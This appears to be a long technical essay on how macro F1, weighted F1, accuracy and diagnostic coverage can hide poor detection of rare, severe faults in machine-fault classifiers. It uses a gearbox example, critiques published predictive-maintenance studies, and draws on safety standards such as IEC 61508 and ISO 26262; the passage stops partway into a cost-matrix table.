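If a paper gives only macro F1, a reader can still work out how bad the worst class could be. Suppose that the average F1 of K classes is M, so the scores add up to KM. None of them can exceed 1, so all the classes except the worst contribute at most K − 1 to this total. The worst class must supply the rest:

worst F1 ≥ KM − (K − 1) = 1 − K(1 − M)

For the gearbox monitor, M is 0.8454 and K is 5, so the worst F1 is at least 1 − 5 × 0.1546 = 0.227. The actual worst F1 is 0.429. The bound is lower because it is calculated as if the other four classes each had an F1 of 1.

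The guarantee disappears once K(1 − M) reaches 1, and that happens sooner when there are many classes:

| Number of classes | Lowest possible F1 if macro F1 is 0.95 | Highest macro F1 that guarantees nothing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.800 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.909 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.950 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.980 |

So a macro F1 of 0.95 is quite reassuring with three classes, but with 20 classes the classifier could still fail completely on one of them. In the power study, a macro F1 of 0.991 over 11 classes is enough to show that no class has an F1 below about 0.90.

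A classifier can come close to these extreme cases in practice when the fault it misses is rare. A gearbox monitor that labeled all 20 cracks normal but made no other errors would have a macro F1 of 0.7998, almost exactly the limit for five classes, because the 20 extra normal labels hardly affect the F1 for normal. Its accuracy would be 0.998 and its weighted F1 0.997, both higher than for the original monitor, which caught six cracks.

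The same argument applies to several classes. If z of the K classes have an F1 of zero, macro F1 can be at most 1 − z/K. With 20 classes, a monitor with an F1 of zero on ten of them cannot score above 0.50, which anyone would notice. If only one class has an F1 of zero, the monitor can still score 0.95, which most readers would consider good.

The bound depends on which formula was used for macro F1. The monitor that caught 1 of 20 cracks had an F1 of averages of 0.895. Putting that number into the bound would imply that every class had an F1 of at least 0.47, but the F1 for shaft crack was 0.095.

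A lower bound on a class's F1 also gives a weaker lower bound on its recall. For a given F1 of f, recall is lowest when precision is perfect, where it equals f / (2 − f). An F1 of at least 0.227 therefore guarantees only that recall is at least 0.128. If a paper reports macro recall, it is better to apply the bound to that directly. For the gearbox monitor, this guarantees a recall of at least 0.143 in every class.

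For weighted F1, the guarantee depends on the prevalence of the class. If weighted F1 is W, a class with prevalence p can have pulled the average down by at most 1 − W, so

F1 of the class ≥ 1 − (1 − W) / p

The gearbox monitor's weighted F1 is 0.9887, which gives these results:

| Class | Prevalence | Lowest possible F1 | Actual F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 90% | 0.987 | 0.995 |
| Sensor drift | 5% | 0.774 | 0.957 |
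| Imbalance | 3% | 0.623 | 0.938 |
| Bearing wear | 1.8% | 0.372 | 0.909 |
| Shaft crack | 0.2% | no guarantee | 0.429 |

A weighted F1 of W does not rule out an F1 of zero for a class whose prevalence is 1 − W or less. For shaft crack, weighted F1 would have to exceed 0.998 to rule this out.

Accuracy has the same limitation because it is the average of per-class recall, weighted by class size. An accuracy of 0.989 on 10,000 samples means 110 errors. The test set has only 20 cracks, so the monitor could have misclassified all of them.

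### What a reported spread adds

Opitz recommends publishing the recall of each class if there are few classes, and the variance of the class scores if there are too many to list. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is a poor substitute for the full list, but together with macro F1 it gives a lower and an upper limit on the worst class's score.

The floor comes from Samuelson's inequality, which Sharma (2017), in *Remark On Variance Bounds*, traces to Paul Samuelson in 1968 and, in another form, to Edmond Laguerre in 1880. If the worst score lies a distance d below the mean, the other K − 1 scores must together lie d above it. They add least to the variance if they share this distance equally. Even then, the standard deviation s is at least d / √(K − 1), so

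worst F1 ≥ M − s√(K − 1)

The ceiling comes from the Bhatia–Davis inequality. If m is the worst score, then (1 − F1)(F1 − m) cannot be negative for any class, since every F1 lies between m and 1. Averaging this product over the classes gives (1 − M)(M − m) − s², which cannot be negative either. Rearranging gives

worst F1 ≤ M − s² / (1 − M)

Both formulas use the population standard deviation, which divides by K, not K − 1. For the gearbox monitor, this standard deviation is 0.210, so the worst F1 must lie between 0.42 and 0.56. The actual score of 0.43 is close to the lower bound because a single class is far below the rest. The worst F1 is nearer the upper bound when several classes are about equally weak.

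With few classes, the largest possible variance can be lower than the formula's limit. *The maximum variance of a finite dataset* (L., 2025) gives the example of five numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.1. The Bhatia–Davis inequality allows a variance of up to 0.09, but five such numbers can have a variance of at most 0.04.

*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) shows how much the spread across classes can reveal. The researchers simulated the piston engine of a Cessna 172P in normal operation and with 19 types of fault. For each simulated flight, they ran a second, fault-free simulation with the same starting conditions and subtracted its sensor readings from the originals. They gave the classifier both the original readings and these differences, which they call "paired-mirror residuals". Their best model had a macro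 F1 of 0.967 and a standard deviation across the classes of 0.099.

Wei and colleagues appear to average the class F1 scores, because one of their models has a macro F1 of 0.961, below both its macro precision (0.964) and its macro recall (0.962). The bounds therefore apply. Given only the best model's macro F1 of 0.967, its worst class could have any F1 between 0.34 and 0.967. If the reported standard deviation of 0.099 is the population version, the range narrows to between about 0.54 and 0.67. They do not state which version they used, but the sample version would move these limits by only about 0.01. With either version, at least one class has an F1 far below the average.

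Wei and colleagues do not list the F1 of every class, but they report that nearly all the errors of a slightly weaker model with the same inputs involved two classes, normal operation and a fault called "engine requires maintenance". The other 18 classes had F1 scores at or close to 1. If the best model behaves similarly, the F1 of its worst class is probably near 0.67, the highest value that the reported mean and standard deviation allow. Eighteen scores of 1 and two of 0.67 would give exactly that mean and standard deviation.

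The accuracy of 0.967, or 16 errors on 480 test flights, also fits this explanation. Each class has 24 test flights, so if all the errors fell on those two classes, the model got a third of their 48 flights wrong.

Every class in this test set is the same size, so accuracy and macro recall are identical, and switching between them would not have revealed the problem. The poorly classified fault may well be mild, since Wei and colleagues explain that it develops very slowly and barely changes the sensor readings during the observation window. But the model seems to struggle most to tell a healthy engine from one that needs maintenance, and a macro F1 of 0.967 does not show that.

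The spread can also change how two models compare. Among the other combinations of inputs and models that Wei and colleagues tested, one had a macro F1 of 0.949 with a standard deviation of 0.149, and another had 0.944 with 0.126. The first has a slightly higher average, but its worst class has an F1 between 0.30 and 0.51, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the second. These ranges overlap, so we would need the scores for each class to know which model does better on its worst class.

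## When a fault class is never predicted

The bounds above require every class to have an F1 score. A class may not have one if the classifier never predicts it. Suppose the developers of the gearbox monitor switch off its shaft-crack label, so the 8 samples that used to get that label are now labeled normal. Recall for cracks falls to 0/20 = 0. Precision becomes 0/0, which is undefined, because the monitor no longer predicts any cracks.

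Whether F1 has a value then depends on how one calculates it. The formula that uses counts gives 2 × 0 / (2 × 0 + 20 + 0) = 0. The harmonic mean of precision and recall gives no answer, because one of its two inputs is missing. The two formulas agree for any class that the model gets right at least once, so the difference is easy to overlook, but it can change the average a great deal:

| Gearbox monitor | F1 for shaft crack | Macro F1 |
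|---|---:|---:|
| Original, which catches 6 of 20 cracks | 0.43 | 0.845 |
| Crack label off, F1 counted as zero | 0 | 0.760 |
| Crack label off, class left out of the average | none | 0.950 |

In the last row, disabling the crack warning seems to have improved the monitor by a tenth of a point.

The same problem arises when a model predicts a fault class but is wrong every time. Precision and recall are then both zero, so their harmonic mean is again 0/0.

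*Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) shows that as the sample grows, a smaller share of all possible confusion matrices leave a score undefined. But a larger test set may not help with rare faults, because a model trained mostly on normal data may never predict them.

### What the software does

Scikit-learn's *f1_score* function computes F1 from the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, so a fault with test cases but no predictions gets an F1 of zero. When a score is undefined, the function sets it to zero and issues a warning by default. Users can change the *zero_division* setting to score it as 1 or leave the class out of the average.

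scikit-learn's `zero_division` setting affects a class's F1 only if the class appears in neither the true labels nor the predictions, so it can't keep F1 from counting a fault that is in the test set but never predicted. It affects precision whenever the model never predicts the class. With its crack label off, the gearbox monitor would have a macro precision of 0.939 if shaft crack were left out of the average, compared with 0.751 if the missing precision counted as zero.

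A class can also be left out of the average before any division takes place. Unless the user supplies a list of classes, scikit-learn averages only over those that occur in the data or the predictions. In an example from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), one class was absent, and the same predictions scored 0.667 without a user-supplied list and 0.444 with one.

The popular package caret, written for the statistical programming language R, instead returns NA ("not available") for precision when the model never predicts the class, as Kuhn documents in *Calculate recall, precision and F values*. It calculates F1 from precision and recall rather than from counts, so F1 is NA as well. The package's summary function, which Kuhn and Mayer describe in *Calculates performance across resamples*, does not remove missing values before averaging, so a single NA makes the whole macro F1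 NA. An analyst who wants a number then has to decide how to handle the missing class. Another R package, yardstick, automatically drops the class and issues a warning, which readers of the published score won't see.

Zero is the better choice for a fault that has test cases, because the model missed all of them. If a fault has no test cases and no predictions, there is no evidence of how well the model detects it, so any number would be arbitrary.

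### A macro F1 that is too high

In *A Comparative Study of Imbalance-Handling Methods in Multiclass Predictive Maintenance*, Alnahhal, Tabash and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on AI4I 2020, a synthetic dataset of 10,000 samples that imitates a milling machine. The seven classes are no failure, five types of failure (tool wear, heat dissipation, power, overstrain and random), and "multiple" for failures that occur together. They trained the classifiers on 80% of the samples and tested them on the rest.

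They compared five models: random forest, XGBoost (which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the ones before), a support vector machine, k-nearest neighbours and logistic regression. They trained each with four ways of handling the rare classes:

- no special handling
- duplicating samples of every failure class until each had about 255 to 300
- duplicating only the two rarest classes, which took tool wear from 34 samples to 340 and random failures from 15 to 300
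- giving errors on rare classes more weight in training, with the weights kept between 0.3 and 3

Each combination ran three times with different random seeds. The support vector machine ran out of computing resources when every failure class was duplicated, so 57 of the 60 runs finished.

XGBoost had the highest reported macro F1, 0.842, both with no special handling and with class weights, but it also had zero recall for tool wear and random failures. Alnahhal and colleagues rightly warn that a high overall score can hide this problem. However, with two classes at zero, a macro F1 over all seven classes cannot exceed 5/7, or 0.714, so the reported 0.842 cannot be a macro F1 over all seven.

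The score must therefore leave classes out. Dropping only one of the two would raise the limit to 5/6, or 0.833, which is still too low, so at least one run must have dropped two or more classes. The published recalls give a tighter limit. For a recall of r, F1 is highest when precision is perfect, where it equals 2r / (1 + r):

| Class | XGBoost recall | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No failure | 0.998 | 0.999 |
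| Heat dissipation | 0.889 | 0.941 |
| Power | 0.813 | 0.897 |
| Overstrain | 0.644 | 0.783 |
| Multiple | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| Tool wear | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of all seven | 0.513 | 0.574 |

(The recall for "no failure" is not in the paper but follows from the reported accuracy. The recalls are averages over three runs, and the limit also holds for averages.)

XGBoost's macro F1 over seven classes is thus at most 0.574. The five classes with some correct labels could average at most 0.804, so at least one run probably missed "multiple" entirely too. The paper's error analysis of XGBoost indeed lists no correct labels for that class.

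The other formula for macro F1, which combines average precision with average recall, doesn't explain the score either, because with an average recall of 0.513 the result could not exceed 0.68.

The geometric mean of recalls has the same problem. It should be zero for XGBoost, but the paper gives 0.81. The class-weighted support vector machine has the highest value, 0.85, and Alnahhal and colleagues say it has the best balance between common and rare classes, but it found no tool wear failures or random failures.

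Their balanced accuracy (another name for macro recall) of 0.513 is correct, as it matches the mean of all seven recalls in the table. Recall is defined for any class with test cases, so no class had to be left out of the mean.

All this is inferred from the published tables, since Alnahhal and colleagues do not say how they treated undefined scores. They used the R package caret, whose functions would have returned missing values for exactly these classes. If they then skipped missing values when averaging, they would have got results much like the published ones.

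### Finding more faults can lower the score

Leaving classes with an undefined F1 out of the average penalises a model for starting to detect a rare fault. The class is excluded until the model gets one case right, and then its low F1 pulls the average down.

Alnahhal and colleagues report a trade-off in which macro F1 falls as recall for tool wear rises. For logistic regression, one can undo the effect of the dropped classes by multiplying the published score by the number of classes that had any correct labels and dividing by seven:

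| Handling of rare classes | Tool wear recall | Classes with correct labels | Published macro F1 | Macro F1 over seven classes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 5 | 0.729 | 0.52 |
| All failure classes duplicated | 29% | 6 | 0.628 | 0.54 |
| Two rarest duplicated | 50% | 6 | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| Class weights | 46% | 6 | 0.614 | 0.53 |

This assumes that the same classes dropped out in all three runs, which fits the published geometric means. On that assumption, the trade-off disappears for this model, and macro F1 rises slightly when the model starts to detect tool wear failures. XGBoost's lead over the best of these versions also shrinks, from 0.21 to at most 0.03.

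However, duplicating the two rarest classes lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 0.982 to 0.975. The published figures imply that the model then caught four more tool wear failures per run but raised about 17 more false alarms.

When Alnahhal and colleagues duplicated all the failure classes, XGBoost's recall rose for five of the six and stayed at zero for random failures. Accuracy, balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa all rose slightly, but the published macro F1 fell from 0.842 to 0.762 and the geometric mean fell from 0.81 to 0.67. These two averages probably fell because the model had begun to find a few tool wear failures (2 of 24 over the three runs), so they now included that class's low scores.

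The paper prints one full confusion matrix, for a single run of logistic regression with the two rarest classes duplicated. Recalculating macro F1 from its cells gives 0.572 over seven classes, or 0.668 without the random-failure class. The model predicted random failure three times in this run, each time for a normal sample. Checking whether the label appears among the predictions would therefore not have revealed that the model missed every actual random failure.

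The axes of this matrix also appear to be swapped. The paper puts the true classes in the rows and reports recalls of 91% for power failures and 92% for overstrain. However, only the column totals fit the recalls in its other tables, and caret puts predictions in the rows, according to Kuhn's *Create a confusion matrix*. If the columns hold the true classes, the recalls are 63% and 73%, and the 91% and 92% are precision. Swapping the axes does not change F1, so the recalculated scores are unaffected.

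### How many rare failures the models found

Logistic regression with the two rarest classes duplicated had the best recall for tool wear, at 50%. K-nearest neighbours with either kind of duplication had the best recall for random failures, at 22% (2 of 9 cases over three runs). These percentages are very uncertain because each run had only eight test cases of tool wear and three of random failure.

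Alnahhal and colleagues suggest that duplication may not help classes with fewer than 20 original examples. They may be right, but this dataset is a poor test. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *AI4I 2020 Predictive Maintenance Dataset* (2020), every process has a 0.1% chance of random failure regardless of its settings. No amount of training data would let a model predict these failures from the sensor readings, so k-nearest neighbours presumably found its two by luck.

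Tool wear failures are partly random too. The simulation picks a moment between 200 and 240 minutes of wear at which the tool either fails or is replaced. Of the 120 times this happened, 51 were randomly assigned to be failures and 69 to be replacements. Even a model that could recognise the exact moment would therefore be right more often if it predicted "no failure". XGBoost's zero recall is roughly what one would expect from a model that maximises the number of correct labels. A rare fault with a clear signature in the sensor data might be much easier to learn from 34 examples.

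### Checks for a published score

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) recommends that researchers state how they combined scores and how they handled missing values. If a paper on a fault classifier does not, a reader can often work out whether classes are missing:

- **How many classes are in the average?** If the paper lists the recall of every class, a reader can work out the highest possible macro F1, as for XGBoost above. A higher published score means that classes are missing or that the authors used another formula.
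- **How many classes did the model ever predict, and how many did it ever get right?** Alnahhal and colleagues helpfully publish the first number. Without special handling, their support vector machine used only three of the seven labels in every run, so its macro F1 could be at most 3/7, or 0.429. The paper gives 0.656, which would be 0.28 over all seven classes.
- **What happened to undefined scores?** They may have become zero, become 1 or dropped out. If a paper averages over several runs, the number of classes should be the same in each, or a change in the score may only reflect a class entering or leaving the average.

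Developers can avoid the problem by setting the list of classes before testing and by calculating F1 from the counts. A fault with no test cases should appear in the results as untested.

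## When a rare fault carries most of the risk

A full list of class scores shows which faults a monitor handles badly, but not which of them matter most. For that, safety engineers estimate risk. IEC 61511, an international safety standard, defines it as the combination of the probability of damage and its severity, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary*. For a fault classifier with K classes, one can write this as a sum:

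risk = f₁(1 − R₁)s₁ + … + fₖ(1 − Rₖ)sₖ

Here fᵢ is how often class i occurs in service, 1 − Rᵢ is the chance that the classifier gives it a wrong label, and sᵢ is its severity, the harm expected from one undetected or wrongly named fault of that type. Normal samples belong in the sum too, with the cost of a false alarm in place of the severity. (Giving each class a single severity is a simplification, because a crack labelled bearing wear may do less harm than a crack labelled normal. A cost matrix, which puts a separate cost on each kind of error, avoids it.)

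The argument that a good score can hide a dangerous fault then has four premises:

1. Risk depends on severity, and F1 does not include severity.
2. Some rare faults do far more harm than common ones.
3. Rare faults tend to have lower recall, because a model has few examples of them to learn from.
4. Accuracy and weighted F1 barely move when a model fails on one rare class.

If all four conditions hold, most of the risk can lie in a class that hardly affects the score. The first and fourth follow from the formulas for the scores. The second and third depend on the machine and the data, so they may hold for one monitor but not another.

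### The harm from each kind of error

Suppose one false alarm on the gearbox monitor causes 1 unit of harm, roughly the harm of a needless inspection, and the other errors cause the amounts below. All the severities are invented.

| True class of the mislabelled sample | Errors | Harm per error | Total harm | Share of harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal (false alarm) | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.3% |
| Sensor drift | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.1% |
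| Imbalance | 15 | 5 | 75 | 0.5% |
| Bearing wear | 11 | 20 | 220 | 1.5% |
| Shaft crack | 14 | 1,000 | 14,000 | 97.5% |
| All | 110 | | 14,365 | 100% |

Cracks account for 13% of the errors and 97% of the harm. The severity of 1,000 is a guess, but cracks would still cause most of the harm at a much lower value. All the other errors add up to 365 units of harm, so the 14 crack errors cause half the total once each has a severity of 365/14, or about 26. An operator who can't say whether a mishandled crack is 500 or 5,000 times as bad as a needless inspection can probably still say whether it is more than 26 times as bad.

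Low recall, the third premise, makes the problem worse, but the conclusion can hold without it. If the monitor caught 19 of the 20 cracks, the one it missed would still account for 1,000 of the 1,365 units of harm, or 73%.

The averages can also steer developers towards the wrong improvement. Compare catching ten more cracks with getting rid of every false alarm:

| Change to the monitor | Harm removed | Rise in weighted F1 | Rise in macro F1 |
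|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Catch 16 cracks instead of 6 | 70% | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Remove all 50 false alarms | 0.3% | 0.005 | 0.02 |

A team that tuned the monitor for weighted F1 would work on the false alarms. Macro F1 ranks the two changes correctly.

However, macro averages get this right only because the rarest fault here is also the most harmful. Suppose the monitor's recalls for sensor drift and shaft crack were swapped, so that it caught 96% of cracks and 30% of drifting sensors. Macro recall would stay at 0.829, and accuracy would fall from 0.989 to 0.957 because drift is much more common. But expected harm would fall by about 90%, from 14,365 units to 1,495.

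### Whether rare faults are harder to recognise

The third premise is often true, though "rare" can mean that a fault makes up a small share of the data or that it has few examples in total. Only the second directly limits what a model can learn. The rarest fault in the larger power-line dataset of Manikshete and colleagues, three-phase to ground, has more than 5,000 examples, and the pipeline did better on it than on the single line-to-ground fault.

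A small share can also lower recall through the choice of alarm threshold. Wade, Wilson and colleagues demonstrated this in *Validating Machine-learned Diagnostic Classifiers in Safety Critical Applications with Imbalanced Populations* (2018), for the US Army, which was developing monitors for rotorcraft gearboxes. They simulated one noisy diagnostic reading that tends to be higher for faulty cases than for healthy ones. The faulty cases in their example are people about to turn into zombies. They kept the two distributions fixed and changed only the ratio of healthy to faulty cases, from 499:1 to 1:1. At each ratio they chose the threshold that optimized a particular score.

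At a class ratio of 499:1, with large samples, the threshold with the highest accuracy gave a recall of only 0.17, and the one with the highest F1 gave 0.42. The threshold that maximised informedness, which is recall minus the false alarm rate, gave 0.96. The reading was equally informative throughout, so the missed faults came from the choice of score and not from a shortage of examples.

According to Wade and colleagues, the Army's Aviation Engineering Directorate concluded that informedness and weighted accuracy, which corrects for class imbalance, are better than F1 or plain accuracy for safety-critical parts. The simulation supports this if misses are serious enough. The informedness threshold raised false alarms on about 6% of healthy cases. With 499 healthy cases for every real fault, that is about 30 false alarms per fault, compared with fewer than one for the F1 threshold. Whether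 30 needless inspections are justified depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, which neither informedness nor F1 takes into account.

Some faults have low recall because their data resemble those of other classes. In *SCANIA Component X dataset*, Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues (2024) published records of an anonymous engine part in Scania trucks. The task is to classify each part by how close it is to failure, with one class for healthy trucks and four for successively shorter times to failure. When the researchers reduced the data to two dimensions, all five classes were mixed together. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences that a model could still use. But parts 11 and 13 time steps from failure fall into different classes and may well give almost the same readings, a problem that more examples would do little to solve.

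To find out why a class is weak, developers can train the model on a quarter, half and all of the available examples and check whether recall is still rising. If it isn't, they can lower the threshold and count the extra false alarms. If they can catch the fault only by flagging a large share of normal samples, it probably needs a better sensor.

### How rarity and severity trade off

The harm calculation above uses each fault's frequency in the test set, where 20 in 10,000 samples are cracks. If cracks are 100 times rarer in service and nothing else changes, the monitor will mishandle 0.14 cracks per 10,000 samples instead of 14. The harm from cracks then falls to 140 units out of 505, or 28%, and bearing wear becomes the largest source of harm, at 44%.

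This is a serious objection, because Wade and colleagues warn that the true ratio of healthy to faulty machines is often unknown. Severity may be just as uncertain. The table shows the share of harm due to cracks under different assumptions about both:

| Frequency of cracks in service | 100 units per crack error | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same as in the test set | 79% | 97% | 99.7% |
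| 10 times rarer | 28% | 79% | 97% |
| 100 times rarer | 4% | 28% | 79% |

A tenfold error in severity has the same effect as a tenfold error in frequency, because the harm depends only on their product. If one of them is ten times lower than the developers assumed, cracks still cause 79% of the harm. If both are ten times lower, their share drops to 28%, and if the frequency is lower still, cracks may hardly matter.

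Frequency is the easier of the two to measure. A fleet operator can divide the number of confirmed cracks by the hours of operation. Technicians can take apart some of the parts that were replaced early, so that cracks in those parts are counted too. Even finding no cracks in a very large number of hours would put an upper limit on the rate.

The best evidence of severity is usually repair bills, downtime and accident records from similar machines. For the truck data, Scania's experts assigned a cost of 7 to 10 units to an unnecessary workshop check and 200 to 500 to a failure that the model misses or predicts too late. One such failure is therefore as bad as 20 to 71 unnecessary checks. That range includes the gearbox monitor's break-even of 26, but it is for trucks that break down by the road. Missing a fault that could injure someone should be assigned a much higher cost.

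The truck data also show that the rarest class need not carry the most risk. A model that labelled all 5,045 test trucks healthy would be 97.2% accurate and would cost 56,100 units. The 60 trucks closest to failure, 1.2% of the fleet, would account for 30,000 of those units, or 53%. The rarest class has only 15 trucks, which were further from failure, and would account for 8%. (False alarms can add up as well. A needless check on each of the 4,903 healthy trucks would cost at least 34,321 units, more than missing all 60 of the most urgent cases.)

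Frequent mild events sometimes do more total harm than rare severe ones. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from earlier critics of risk matrices, which are charts that combine frequency and severity ratings into a risk rating. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the first would get a medium rating and the second a high one. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. If the harm is proportional to the fuel lost, the ratings put the two leaks in the wrong order.

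Safety standards let rarity partly offset severity. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, rates each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are in a situation where it would matter, and how well they could control it. In the tables Krisper reproduces, the most severe and least controllable hazards get the strictest level, D, if the situation arises on almost every drive, and the mildest, A, if most drivers encounter that situation less than once a year. The boundaries between the frequency categories are vague. Krisper asks where "a few times a year" ends and "once a month or more often" begins, and estimates that moving a borderline case from D to C could halve the development effort.

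### What inspections and operators catch

A classifier error does not always lead to an accident, because technicians may find the crack at the next inspection, an operator may hear that something is wrong, or a second monitor may raise the alarm. If such safeguards catch 90% of the cracks that the classifier mishandles, the harm from cracks falls from 14,000 units to 1,400, which is still 79% of the total. The safeguards would have to catch about 97% to reduce that share to half.

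These must be percentages of the cracks the monitor gets wrong, which may be much harder to find than cracks in general. A technician who finds 90% of all cracks might find only half of the ones the monitor gets wrong, because a crack too small to change the vibration may also be too small to see.

A growing crack produces a stream of samples, so the monitor has more than one chance to detect it. With a recall of 0.30 and independent errors, it would mislabel ten samples in a row only about 3% of the time. But ten samples taken from one shaft with one sensor are far from independent, so if the monitor labels the first nine as normal, it will probably label the tenth as normal too.

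Engineers who build redundant safety systems call this common-cause failure, and their rough measure of it is the beta factor. This is the rate of failures that share a cause, as a fraction of one channel's dangerous failure rate. According to IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' institute for workplace safety, a beta factor of 10% or more removes almost all the benefit of redundancy. For example, two monitors that each fail once in 100 demands would fail together once in 10,000 demands if their failures were independent, but about once in 1,000 with a beta factor of 10%.

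IFA accepts manual tests of safety equipment only in exceptional cases, because staff often skip or skimp on them through idleness, pressure of work or poor organisation. Even a properly conducted test can miss a fault. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), a Norwegian guide to predicting the reliability of safety systems, gives the example of a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas in through a special port. The detector can pass this test even if its main ports are blocked.

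Developers can settle this for a particular machine by testing the safeguards on the classifier's own errors. They could take shafts known to be cracked that the monitor labelled normal, mix them with sound ones and give them to technicians who don't know which are which. The share of the cracked shafts that the technicians find then goes into the calculation.

### Diagnostic coverage is also an average

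Safety engineering has its own measure of how well a system detects faults, and it has much the same blind spot. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, calls it diagnostic coverage. (The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the second edition as current and expects a third in early 2027.) As SINTEF gives the definition, it is the rate of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures:

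diagnostic coverage = λ_DD / λ_D

For a single kind of failure, this is just the probability of detection given that the fault exists, which is how *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017), a paper on electronics for spacecraft, defines it. That is recall, provided that any fault label counts as a detection. With several kinds of dangerous failure, each with failure rate λᵢ and coverage cᵢ, the overall figure becomes

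diagnostic coverage = (λ₁c₁ + … + λₙcₙ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ)

Diagnostic coverage is recall weighted by failure rate. It improves on accuracy by leaving out normal operation and harmless failures, which would otherwise dominate the result. But it does not account for severity, so a dangerous failure that stops a conveyor counts as much as an equally frequent one that kills somebody.

The standard applies this measure to faults in the safety system's own hardware, but one can apply the same formula to the gearbox. Here the dangerous faults are bearing wear and shaft crack, and their counts in the test set serve as failure rates. The monitor gives some fault label to 173 of the 180 worn bearings and 11 of the 20 cracked shafts, so its coverage is 184/200, or 92%. The machine-safety standard EN ISO 13849-1 calls coverage from 90% up to 99% "medium". For cracks alone the coverage is 55%, and that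 standard calls anything below 60% "none". If cracks were 100 times rarer, the combined figure would rise to 96%.

The average diagnostic coverage in EN ISO 13849-1 weights each block of a control system by how often it fails dangerously, which makes sense because a very reliable part needs less testing. But IFA warns that a system can reach the required average even though some blocks have coverage below 60%, or no diagnostics at all, and says that engineers must then judge case by case whether the design is acceptable. For programmable electronics that need coverage above 60%, the standard also requires at least 60% separately in the processing unit and in each type of memory.

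ISO 26262 has a similar figure, the single-point fault metric. It is 100% minus the share of the hardware failure rate that comes from faults that no safety mechanism catches and that can violate a safety goal on their own. *Safety Assessment and Design of Dependable Cybercars* (Munir, 2017) lists targets above 90% for level B, 97% for level C and 99% for level D, with none for level A.

The denominator includes safe faults, so a design with many harmless faults gets a higher score. If sensor drift and imbalance count as safe, the same arithmetic gives the gearbox monitor 98.4%, because only 16 of 1,000 faults are both dangerous and undetected. That is enough for level C, even though the monitor misses nearly half of all cracks. Even at level D, the hardware could have a fault that nothing ever detects, as long as it made up less than 1% of the total failure rate.

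But ISO 26262 also limits the absolute rate of random hardware failures, a limit Munir gives as 10 per billion hours for level D. The standard therefore allows a fault that escapes every test only if it is also extremely rare in absolute terms, and F1 has no equivalent limit.

The accuracy of all these figures depends on the failure rates and diagnostic coverage used to calculate them. SINTEF complains that manufacturers exaggerate, and that predicted failure rates are often a tenth or less of those seen in operation. It names over-optimistic estimates of diagnostic coverage as one possible cause.

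### Listing failure modes one at a time

Failure mode and effects analysis avoids the averaging. A team makes a table that lists each way a part can fail, the effects, and what would prevent or detect the failure. A shaft crack has its own row, so its 55% detection rate is visible however well the monitor detects bearing faults.

Some versions calculate a number for each row. PTC's *Criticality Assessment Methods*, a help page from an engineering software company, gives the formula from the US military standard MIL-STD-1629:

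mode criticality = failure effect probability × mode failure rate × operating time

The mode failure rate is the part's failure rate times the share of its failures that take this form. The result is the expected number of times the failure will have the stated effect. It resembles the frequency and wrong-label terms of the risk formula, but the team still has to assess how bad the effect would be.

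Carmakers long used the risk priority number, which closely resembles the risk formula. The team rates severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three ratings, for a result between 1 and 1,000. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* calls the method "seriously flawed". The ratings are ranks, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the product of the ratings has no clear meaning. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), which looks at the same practice in IT security, shows that two scenarios with equal products can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

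Quality Digest (2020) compares two failures, one rated 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and the other rated 3, 8 and 10. Multiplying the ratings gives 240 for both, but the first failure can kill a customer and the second is at worst a minor annoyance. To address this, the old method required attention for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its ratings.

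When a monitor's warning lets staff stop the machine in time, detection reduces the expected harm. Krisper's further objection, that easier detection lowers the risk score without reducing the hazard, therefore goes too far for such a monitor.

The car industry has since moved away from the risk priority number. SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, revised its guidance to put less emphasis on using a threshold on the number as the main reason to act. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains that the joint handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the number with an "action priority". Quality Digest notes that this gives the most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection. In radiation treatment, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) still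 uses the risk priority number but acknowledges that it can mislead, particularly when severity is high and occurrence is low.

The same criticism would apply to the gearbox calculation if its severities were only ranks. Suppose the developers had rated false alarms and sensor drift 1, imbalance 2, bearing wear 3 and shaft crack 4. The order of the faults would be the same, but the total would be 189, and cracks would contribute 56 of that, or 30% instead of 97%. Multiplying by severity is valid only if 1,000 units means a thousand times as much harm as 1 unit, so the developers need to estimate severity in something countable, such as money, hours of downtime or injuries. Krisper recommends giving each quantity a range instead of a single value and running a simulation to carry the uncertainty through to the result.

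## Putting a cost on each error and choosing the alarm threshold

Unlike the risk formula, which has a single severity for each class, a cost matrix can charge more for a needless shutdown than for a needless inspection. The one below keeps the invented severities of the gearbox faults but charges 10 units for stopping a machine whose shaft is sound:

| True class | Predicted normal | Predicted sensor drift | Predicted imbalance | Predicted bearing wear | Predicted shaft crack |
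|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
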